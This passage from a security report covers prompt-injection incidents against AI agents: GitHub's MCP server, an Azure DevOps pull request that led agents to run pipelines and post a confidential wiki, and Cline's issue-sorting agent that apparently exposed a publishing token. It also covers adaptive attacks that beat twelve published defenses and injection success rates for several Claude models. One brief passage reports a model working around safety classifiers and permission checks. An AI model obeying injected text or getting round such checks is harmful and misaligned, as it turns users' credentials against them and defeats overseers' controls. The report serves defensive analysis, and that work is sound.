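In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. The server blocks a call that contains one, although most users can override the block. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection is on by default. The scan would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, because it doesn't look for that kind of information. GitHub acknowledged that the scan would not catch leaks of other data and still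 advised users to limit their tokens' access.

GitHub (2025) announced a second set of changes in December. By default, the server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model, but it leaves visible instructions such as Invariant's. Users can also load individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to save context space, but it also helps security, since an agent with only read tools cannot open a pull request.

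The most relevant change was Lockdown mode, which users have to switch on. In public repositories, it hides text by anyone without push access (the right to change the project's code directly). It would have hidden the planted issue, but also most of what the user had asked about, because outsiders write many of the issues in a public project. GitHub's documentation for its automated agents lists sorting issues, planning work from them and detecting spam among the jobs for which users can reasonably turn Lockdown mode off. The mode is therefore most useful for tasks that don't require text from outsiders.

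GitHub went further in Agentic Workflows, a separate product in which agents run automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub acknowledges in *Under the hood* (2026) that an injected agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The product puts the agent behind a firewall, but that cannot prevent such leaks if the agent's job includes writing to GitHub. An owner can therefore also limit which repositories the agent reads and how trustworthy a text must be before the agent sees it. By default, an agent in a public repository sees only text that meets an "approved" level of trust, but GitHub's reference page gives "all" as the default for which repositories it may read. GitHub recommends using the repository limit to prevent reads that the task doesn't need.

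These settings rely on labels. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains that data from a private repository carries a label naming that repository, and an agent can read the data only if its own label already includes that name. This is close to Invariant's rule, but it can distinguish private data from public data. The ordinary MCP server's code now has simpler labels too. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents a version from May, describes labels that mark a tool's results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. A separate service enforces these labels, which is consistent with Invariant's view that patching the server could not fully solve the problem.

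Agentic Workflows was open to much the same attack. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma Security disclosed a demonstration called GitLost in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. Aident, which sells software for agents, blames the combination of these conditions rather than the injection alone, as Invariant had a year earlier.

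### The same pattern in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, holds code, internal wikis and pipelines, which are automated jobs that test and release software. On July 21, 2026, Manifold Security disclosed that a pull request in Azure DevOps could make a reviewer's agent act against other projects. Underhill (2026) emphasizes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent reached the sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

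*Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, reports that the untrusted input was the description of a pull request, part of which the website did not display but the MCP server passed to the model. When the reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent used the reviewer's credentials to start a pipeline in a project where the attacker had no rights, read a confidential wiki page and post its contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. Manifold's researcher, Francisco Rosales, confirmed the chain with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Like Invariant's attack, this was a demonstration, but it went beyond a leak because running a pipeline can change software that people are using.

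Microsoft had already added a defense called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text to help the model treat it as data. Spotlighting covered the tools that return wiki pages and pipeline output, but not the one that returns pull request descriptions. Extending it to that tool would be an obvious but partial fix, because the model can still ignore the markers. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report. When Manifold published, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

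The attacker in this case was a contributor with access to one project, whereas anyone with a GitHub account could have written Invariant's issue. A filter like Lockdown mode might have let the text through, because it accepts text from people who can change the project's code. Limiting the agent to the project under review would have kept it away from the other project's pipeline, regardless of who wrote the description. Secure.com recommends this limit and advises giving a review agent no tools for running pipelines, reading wikis or posting comments. Removing the comment tool would be a drawback for the many teams that want the agent to post its review. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* lists indirect injection and the confused deputy as risks of Microsoft's server, and notes that administrators can restrict which groups of tools an agent may use.

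A week after Manifold's disclosure, MCP received its largest revision so far. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision leaves more enforcement to developers, so they cannot count on the protocol to impose such limits.

In August, Microsoft made a hosted version of the Azure DevOps server generally available. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) quotes Farhan Shahnewaz, a Microsoft engineer, who argues that users no longer need to keep a token in a file, where it might leak, and that the assistant gets exactly the developer's permissions. Both are improvements, and the second prevents the fault in Hardy's compiler. But Manifold's attacker did not need the agent to exceed the reviewer's permissions, because the reviewer could already open the confidential page.

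## Cline: from an issue-sorting agent to a software release

In the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations, a developer asked an agent to do something and could have watched it work. Cline, the company behind an open-source coding assistant of the same name, ran an agent that started automatically whenever someone opened an issue in the project's public repository. In February 2026, an unknown party used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's software. The theft probably began with that agent, although the agent itself did not have permission to publish.

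### Build pipelines, shared caches and publishing credentials

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test a project's code, assemble it into a package and send the package to users. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. Each job is triggered by an event, such as a change to the code, a set time of night or a new issue. GitHub normally runs the job on a temporary machine that it discards afterwards.

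Most projects depend on many libraries written by other people. Downloading them for every job is slow, so a job can save copies in a build cache for later jobs to reuse. The cache outlasts the temporary machines that run the jobs, and jobs with different purposes can share it. The safety of a job that uses cached files therefore depends on every job that could have put them there.

The pipeline also needs a credential to publish a package. Cline distributed its code editor extension through two stores, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, and its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. All three accept uploads from anyone with the right token. Cline's pipeline held a token for each so that it could publish a test version every night unattended. Many editors install extension updates automatically, so someone who stole the store tokens could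 put code on users' machines without the users doing anything.

### From a private report to an unauthorized package

Cline's maintainers added the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, on December 21, 2025. To save them work, it read each new issue and wrote a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an outsider could have used the agent to reach Cline's releases. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, then followed up with a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address, but got no substantive answer. Khan published the details on February 9.

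Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company removed the agent's workflow (an automated process on GitHub) within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's report. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

The company had missed one credential, an npm token that was still valid. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the company released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorized one seven minutes later. By then, users had downloaded the unauthorized version about 4,000 times, according to Sai Likhith (2026) in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Likhith's employer, the security company StepSecurity, had flagged the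 unauthorized release 14 minutes after it appeared.

Ordinary installs are enough to explain that number of downloads. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Henrik Plate (2026) counts 418,545 downloads of the package in the preceding month, or roughly 4,600 in an average eight hours. The publisher didn't have to lure anyone, because people who installed Cline in the usual way got the new version.

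The package's only change from the previous release was an added installation step that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The advisory rates the severity as low, and Plate thinks the incident looks more like a prank than a serious attack. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine because it is designed to have broad access and run a service continuously in the background. But Plate points out that this installation did not set up or start the service.

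Michael Bargury (2026), who investigated the incident in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects to the low rating because an outsider had gained the ability to publish Cline's software. The rating is reasonable for what this package did, but it reflects little of the danger of the stolen token, whose holder could just as easily have published a program that stole passwords.

### What each part could do and what it could cause

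The danger lay in the agent's authority, which includes both its own permissions and what it could cause through other systems. Cline had limited some of those permissions, and a review of the permissions alone would have been reassuring.

| Who or what | Could do directly | Could bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | Open an issue | Start the agent and give it instructions |
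| The issue-sorting agent | Run commands, read the code, write to issues | Influence the nightly release job through the shared cache |
| The nightly release job | Publish test versions | Publish production versions with the same tokens |

According to Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a report from the security company Aikido, Anthropic's software for running Claude in GitHub Actions responds by default only to people who can change the repository. Cline deliberately turned that restriction off, with good reason, because the agent was meant to sort outsiders' issues too. But this let anyone start the agent and exposed it to text written by strangers.

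Cline let the agent run any command on the job's machine, edit files and fetch web pages. Sorting issues requires none of these permissions, and Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests the job needs. Cline's setup was a clearer breach of least privilege than Copilot's broad search in EchoLeak, which there was much more reason to allow.

The agent's repository token, on the other hand, let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The agent held no publishing credentials, and the only secret directly within its reach was the key that Cline used to pay for Anthropic's models. Someone who reviewed the token and the list of secrets might have expected a hijacked agent to post misleading comments and run up a bill.

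GitHub, however, also let the agent's job write to the shared cache. At the time, every job on a project's main branch had that permission, even if it never used the cache. Cline's maintainers had not asked for it, so it was easy to overlook. The nightly release job, which did hold the publishing tokens, took files from the same cache. An attacker who controlled the agent's machine could therefore take control of the release job and get the tokens. The email assistant whose summaries a second program mailed out had the same kind of indirect authority.

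This chain had two confused deputies. The agent used its permission to run commands on a stranger's behalf, and the release job used its permission to publish while working with files that a stranger could have altered. David C's warning that engineers can only reduce the risk applies to the agent, because a language model decides what it does. The release job was an ordinary program, so Cline could fix it by changing which files it trusted.

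The last row of the table concerns tokens that Cline intended for test versions but that could also publish production versions. Both stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its test and production extensions under the same publisher identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and production releases.

This undid two precautions. Cline's production release job did not use the cache, so the attack through the agent could not reach it, but the nightly job did use the cache and held equally powerful tokens. Cline also told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, which had reduced the exposure. But that approval was part of Cline's own release process, and someone with a valid token can upload to npm without going through that process.

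### What is known about the theft

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using a personal key for the model. In every attempt, the agent ran code that an outsider had supplied. Khan inferred the rest of the chain from Cline's public configuration and from experience with similar flaws in other projects. After the unauthorized release, Khan added a statement that there had been no overt testing on Cline's own repository. The AI Incident Database reproduces the statement in *Incident 1680*.

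Someone else targeted the real agent. In archived GitHub activity records, Bargury found an issue from January 28 whose title contained instructions for the agent. An unknown account had opened it 12 days before Khan's post, so the account's owner cannot have learned the method from the post. Bargury thinks the owner copied the method from Khan's mirror, which was public while Khan was still waiting for Cline to reply. If so, Khan's testing avoided Cline's systems but still revealed the method, and a private copy would have been safer.

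Two later observations are consistent with a theft around that time. Khan noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline.

This evidence makes it likely that the token was stolen through the agent, but none of it shows the token leaving Cline's pipeline. In *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the security company SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was taken. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials, but says only that a third party used one of them. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) goes further and says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had found. Snyk is a security partner of Cline, so it has no obvious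 reason to exaggerate, but it offers no further evidence for its claim.

It is also uncertain who published the package. Bargury has high confidence that the owner of the January account was responsible for both the theft and the publication. But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of the investigation, lists as an open question whether that person published the package or a third party had obtained the tokens. Bargury suspects a bug hunter rather than a criminal, because the package did no obvious damage and the same account had just probed another company's repository that was set up for such testing. The account no longer exists, and Khan has denied owning it.

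### Removing the agent, or just its tools

Cline first deleted the workflow that ran the agent, which immediately closed the known attack path without relying on any change in the model's behavior. The maintainers then had to go back to sorting issues themselves. Cline told Khan that any future agent of this kind would have stricter limits on its privileges and access to secrets.

A less drastic fix would have been to keep the agent but remove its ability to run commands and edit files. An injected instruction could still have made it post a false or rude reply to an issue, but it could not have tampered with the cache. Losing those abilities seems a minor drawback for an agent whose whole job is to read and answer issues.

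Neither change would have fixed the release job. A stranger who got code to run in another job on the main branch could still have reached the tokens the same way. Attackers were breaking into build pipelines before anyone put agents in them. Snyk compares Cline to Ultralytics, an AI software project whose pipeline had a misconfigured trigger. In December 2024, attackers used that trigger to insert code and publish malicious packages, without injecting instructions into a model. Cline's agent made entry easier because an attacker only had to write an issue.

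### Keeping the cache out of releases

Cline also stopped using the cache in the jobs that hold publishing credentials. Nothing that another job leaves in the cache can now affect a release, even if the agent obeys every instruction it reads. The release job has to download its libraries again, which Khan estimates takes a few minutes. This is probably the best of Cline's repairs for the time it adds.

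Every project had to make that change for itself until June 2026, when GitHub changed the default. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job that non-collaborators can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Anyone could open an issue in Cline's repository, so the rule as GitHub describes it would have covered Cline's agent. Most ordinary jobs keep their old access. A few projects run somewhat slower because jobs that outsiders can trigger no longer save files for later, and GitHub suggests moving that work to a separate, trusted job.

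The rule depends on who can trigger a job, but the job may read text written by other people. Jobs that run on a schedule still have full access, for instance, and an owner might well schedule an agent to go through the day's issues every evening. Owners can now deal with such cases themselves. A later GitHub setting limits cache access for individual workflows or jobs, and another lets owners list who may trigger workflows.

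### Separating test credentials from production ones

Khan recommended that Cline publish its test versions under different names, with credentials that work only for those versions. On npm, this would mean a second package with its own token. On the two stores, Cline would need a second publisher account, because a token there covers everything its publisher offers.

With that separation, an attacker who compromised the nightly job could still have published a malicious test version, but only the users who had chosen to try unfinished software would have been at risk. The main drawback is that testers would have to switch to the new package and Cline would have more accounts to manage.

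The repairs Cline listed for Khan on February 10 did not include this one. It matters less once the release job ignores the cache, but it would also limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw. That is also a reason to judge a credential by everything it can publish rather than by the job it was created for.

### Revoking the right token

On February 9, Cline began rotating the credentials, which means revoking the old ones and issuing replacements. It successfully rotated the tokens for the two stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one kept working. Cline had checked the result on npm's page for managing the organization's tokens, which listed no active ones, but that page did not show the exposed token.

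Cline had a second chance to catch the mistake when Khan passed on the anonymous claim that its credentials still worked. On February 11, Cline replied that it had revoked all of them. It had also audited every release since December 21 and found nothing unauthorized, but an audit of published releases could not show whether someone still held a working token. Testing whether npm still accepted the old token would have been a more direct check. Six days after Cline's reply, someone used that token to publish the package.

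According to Cline's advisory, the company has since revoked the token and now publishes to npm using credentials tied to GitHub Actions. Under this method, called trusted publishing, the registry is set up in advance to accept a package from a particular pipeline. The pipeline gets a temporary credential for each job, so there is no long-lived token to steal. GitHub had recommended trusted publishing in *Strengthening npm security* (2025), four months before the incident.

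Cline seems to have been using trusted publishing already. Likhith reports that earlier legitimate releases came through it, and treats the switch to a manual upload as one of the clearest warning signs. Plate concludes from the package's public records that Cline had turned on trusted publishing but had not turned off token publishing, so npm still accepted the long-lived token. The advisory does not mention whether Cline has now blocked tokens. In *Stop Rotating npm Tokens. Delete Them*, the software group Optimism describes moving six packages to trusted publishing and deleting every static token on its account. It also advises others to set each package to reject tokens.

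Deleting the token would have prevented the February 17 release even if a thief had copied it weeks earlier. Deleting the token alone would not have protected the nightly job, because an attacker who controls a job allowed to publish can misuse its temporary credential while the job runs. Trusted publishing therefore complements removing the cache but doesn't replace it.

npm has since gained an option that would help with both problems. Under staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, a new version waits at the registry until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. Cline's own approval step could be bypassed with a token, but this one cannot, because the registry itself enforces it. The drawback is that someone has to be available to approve each release, which is awkward for test versions published every night. A narrower change came in July. According to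 GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), automation tokens that skip this second proof can no longer create new tokens or add maintainers. That makes it harder for a thief to take over an account, but the listed restrictions do not cover publishing a package.

### Agents in other build pipelines

Other companies had configurations like Cline's. Daelman reports that Aikido found at least five Fortune 500 companies whose pipelines let agents with access to powerful credentials read text from strangers. Aikido did not publish details of most of these cases, and it says only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to an attack. It describes only Google's case in full.

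Google also used an agent to sort issues in the public repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line assistant. The agent had much more limited tools than Cline's. It could run only four commands, three of which viewed, edited or commented on issues. But it ran with a key for Google's models, a token for Google's cloud services and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido tested a private copy with harmless credentials and got the agent to write secrets into the text of an issue. In the public repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

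Cline's agent had few secrets but almost unlimited tools, whereas Google had restricted its agent's tools and left it with access to valuable secrets. An attacker could publish those secrets through the agent's ordinary tool for editing issues, without a shared cache or a second job. Restricting an agent's tools is therefore reassuring only if the agent has no secrets that the remaining tools could reveal.

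Daelman advises against letting such agents write to issues. That would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from labeling or answering issues. Daelman also recommends treating the model's output as untrusted, which interferes less with the work. If the agent only has to pick a label, for example, an ordinary program could check that the label is one of the project's and then apply it, so the model could run without any of the repository's credentials.

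Developers can also try to keep strangers' text out of the prompt. Snyk says they should never insert an issue's title directly into the prompt, and compares this to SQL injection. But an agent that sorts issues still has to read them. Daelman found that even when Claude fetched the text with its own tools, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged token from a Claude workflow open to everyone.

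Many pipelines need this kind of attention. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, counts thousands of public workflows that run agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wiz found widespread misconfigurations and, in some non-default setups, ways for outsiders to bypass the limits on who could start the agent.

It is hard to tell from the model alone which of these workflows an attacker could exploit. *GitInject* (2026), a study of injection attacks in real pipelines, argues that the usual simulated tests are unsuitable because they intercept the agent's tool calls and replay prepared results. In a real pipeline, the outcome depends on whether the sandbox exposes secrets, which network connections it allows, where the job stores its credentials and what its token permits. Cline's shared cache is another such detail, and a test limited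 to the agent's own tool calls would have missed it.

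## Twelve defenses under adaptive attack: what filters and training achieve

Many of the repairs to Copilot, GitHub's server and Cline limited what an injected instruction could reach without changing the model. Developers also try to get the model to ignore injected instructions, or to catch them before the model acts on them. If this worked reliably, an agent could keep the broad permissions that make it useful. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses of this kind. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

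### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest defense is to add words to the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses in its Azure DevOps server, marks which text the model should trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the hotel example, the model would read the request for a summary both before and after the email, so the stranger's text would no longer come last.

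A developer can also train the model on example attacks so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this for prompt injection. Their designers hope that a model trained on enough known attacks will also resist new ones.

A filter is a separate detector that reads the incoming text or the model's output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is also a filter, but its design is proprietary. Filters are popular because a company can add one to an existing agent without changing the agent or its model. The EchoLeak attack got past the filter in Copilot.

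Two of the defenses use a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspect text, with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from something in the tool output, and MELON flags it.

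### How the study worked

Nasr and colleagues include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of them were testing their own industry's products. They used both automated and human attacks. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored its effect on the defended system and used the score to improve the next proposal. Some used reinforcement learning, some used evolutionary search, and one used calculations from the model's internal values. For each defense, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated scoring can count a failed attack as a success.

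The researchers tested human attacks through an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges combined AgentDojo tasks with various models and defenses. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each try, and they beat every challenge. The researchers also ran their evolutionary search on a subset of the cases, where it succeeded 69% of the time and the participants succeeded 100% of the time. A case counted toward the 100% if any participant succeeded, so the comparison is between one program and the participants' combined attempts.

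### Prompt injection results

Ten of the twelve defenses deal with prompt injection. The researchers tested eight of these on AgentDojo and the other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, without tools, following the original papers.

| Defense | Method | Result of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Added prompt | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
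| StruQ | Training | Every case tested (making the model output a set phrase) |
| Protect AI's detector | Filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case (switching the model to another task) |

The contrast with static attacks is clearest on AgentDojo. Its static attacks succeeded against the two prompting defenses in as few as 1% of cases, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2% for their own defense. The setting was the same, so most of the jump to 95% or more must come from better attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without an added prompt. Extending spotlighting to pull request descriptions in Azure DevOps is therefore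 unlikely to help much.

The researchers say training failed because it used fixed examples. In earlier research on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks throughout, and then only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

Filters, by contrast, fail because a successful injection often looks like ordinary correspondence, and a filter that checks it out of context cannot detect that it conflicts with what the user wants. For example, a hotel may have a good reason to ask for a guest's dates. A stricter filter would catch more injections but also block more legitimate messages, and the filters already had more false alarms than the other defenses. Even at the strictest setting, competitors produced 123 successful injections.

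Keeping MELON's design secret seems to add only modest protection. An attacker who knew nothing about the design succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 95% for one who knew it.

The remaining two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. RPO adds an optimized prompt, and Circuit Breakers is a form of training. Attacks on RPO succeeded in 96% or 98% of cases, depending on the method, and attacks on Circuit Breakers in 100%. The study counts both among its twelve defenses, but these results do not measure whether a stranger's email can redirect an agent. Attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against eight of the ten injection defenses.

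### What the rates can and cannot support

A near-zero success rate for static attacks is poor evidence that a defense will hold against someone trying to beat it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 14 used automated optimization, but that researchers still tested defenses mainly against static, handwritten templates.

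The rates in the table should not be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them because the tests followed each defense paper's procedure and used different attacks. The choice of benchmark can also change the rate substantially. In results from Jia and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an adaptive attack on SecAlign, an earlier relative of Meta SecAlign, succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. The gap between 71% for PIGuard and 96% for Meta SecAlign is therefore no reason to prefer filters to training. The competition's totals of 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching are even less suitable for a ranking because they don't include the number of attempts.

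The researchers also didn't try to measure how hard each defense was to break. They gave the attacker ample computing power because they consider a defense insecure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware. A company that mostly faces copied, unsophisticated attacks might still value a defense that takes a day to break. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful but limited.

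A real attacker also gets less feedback than the competitors did, since the sender of an email normally can't see what the recipient's assistant does with it. But attackers can practice on their own copy of a product, as Khan did with Cline's agent, so limited feedback probably makes attacks slower and harder rather than impossible.

None of the twelve defenses restricted what the agent was allowed to do, so the study's results aren't evidence against controls such as a narrow access token. Narisetty and colleagues call defenses inside the model or its input "in-band" and outside checks on the agent's actions "out-of-band". They had no evidence that out-of-band defenses would fail in the same way, but they point out that researchers had mostly tested those with static attacks too. The few exceptions include their own small test of a system called Progent.

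### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

CAISI's tests had already shown that repeated attempts help an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The article reports success rates as high as 92% for rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

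If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of failing *n* times in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.047, this is about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported figure is a little lower for ten attempts and much lower for a hundred.

One possible explanation is that some targets are harder than others. Imagine that 37% of the test cases never yield and that each attempt on the remaining 63% has a 7.5% chance. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but repeated attempts now give different results:

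| Attempts | Reported | Same chance every time | 37% of cases never yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The two assumed numbers were chosen to match the results for one attempt and a hundred, so the match there is expected. The match for ten attempts is more interesting because nothing was adjusted to fit it, but it doesn't prove that 37% of the cases were safe.

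The attempts may also have depended on one another. If an attacker tries a hundred variations on one bad idea, most of them will probably fail. On this explanation, the hundred attempts were equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. Learning from failures would have the opposite effect, so if the attacker did learn here, something else outweighed it.

If some cases are immune, an attacker gains nothing by continuing to try them, but if the attempts were too similar, a new kind of attempt might break the cases that held. The published averages fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

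Neither explanation helps much when an attacker sends one email to many people. If the average of 4.7% applied to 1,000 assistants that each read the message once, the attacker could expect about 47 successes. If the outcomes depended on one another, the total would be less predictable, since the message might work on hundreds of assistants or on none, but the average would stay the same.

The Opus 4.5 figures are dated, and accounts of their source differ. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to adaptive tests of coding agents, while The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark. According to hugobowne in *Gray Swan*, Gray Swan and Anthropic later found and corrected grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. If the figures came from that benchmark, the corrected ones might differ.

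### Results for newer models

Developers publish results like these in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards show large improvements, though not at every step or in every setting.

According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic found a later model, Opus 4.8, somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7.

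Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. TechFeed reports results from a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and model developers. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests.

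The headline overstates the result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might encounter, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The true rate could be higher, because the scenarios are not a random sample and a future attacker can study the model for longer than the testers did.

Another limitation of the Gray Swan benchmark is that it uses a fixed set of attacks from public competitions, 1,130 by TechFeed's count. A fixed set of strong attacks is a better test than a few templates, but it is still closer to a static test than to an attacker who works on one particular model. The benchmark may also become too easy as models improve. TechFeed says the Gray Swan benchmark replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the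 older one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports prompt injection tests in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Fable 5.1 matched or improved on its predecessor in every test and was Anthropic's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. The tests included a product feature that can pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the results don't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

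Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5, with the caveat that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can evidently improve at resisting injection while refusing fewer malicious requests from users, which is another reason to keep injection and jailbreak results separate. The newest model, Fable 5.2, was released on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

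These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's and Google's. VentureBeat, writing about Opus 4.8, singled out Anthropic for reporting its injection results separately for each setting, which other developers' cards did not do. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from the older Gray Swan test, and both companies have since released newer models.

### Robustness as one layer

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Narisetty et al.). David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks much the same. Anthropic's staff sound more confident about progress. Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though he was claiming an improvement, not that the problem was solved.

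Anthropic also uses safeguards outside the model. The Fable 5.1 card describes detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The default mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both, since the detectors check incoming data and the classifier checks the agent's actions.

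This is a good argument for having both, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the detectors miss one attack in ten and the classifier also misses one in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that both will miss, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several filters combined. The model itself can also bypass a defense. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Such problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

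In VentureBeat's figures, added safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and settings differ, so the attacker's persistence may not fully explain the weaker effect, but the second result is more relevant to a company that expects determined attackers.

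Model robustness is still worth having alongside strict permissions, because an attack can do harm using only permitted actions. Even the email assistant with the narrowest permissions could repeat a false claim from a stranger's email, and the one that answers routine mail must be allowed both to read and to send, so an injected instruction could make it leak what it reads.

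## Progent and related systems: checking every tool call against a rule

Capability gating allows a tool call only if a rule outside the model permits that call with those arguments. For example, an assistant that answers routine mail needs permission to send, but a rule could limit it to addresses in the user's contacts, and a program outside the model could check every message against that rule. An injection may still fool the model, but the resulting call must also satisfy the rule.

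### How the gate decides

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a gate between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum sum or a pattern that an address must match.

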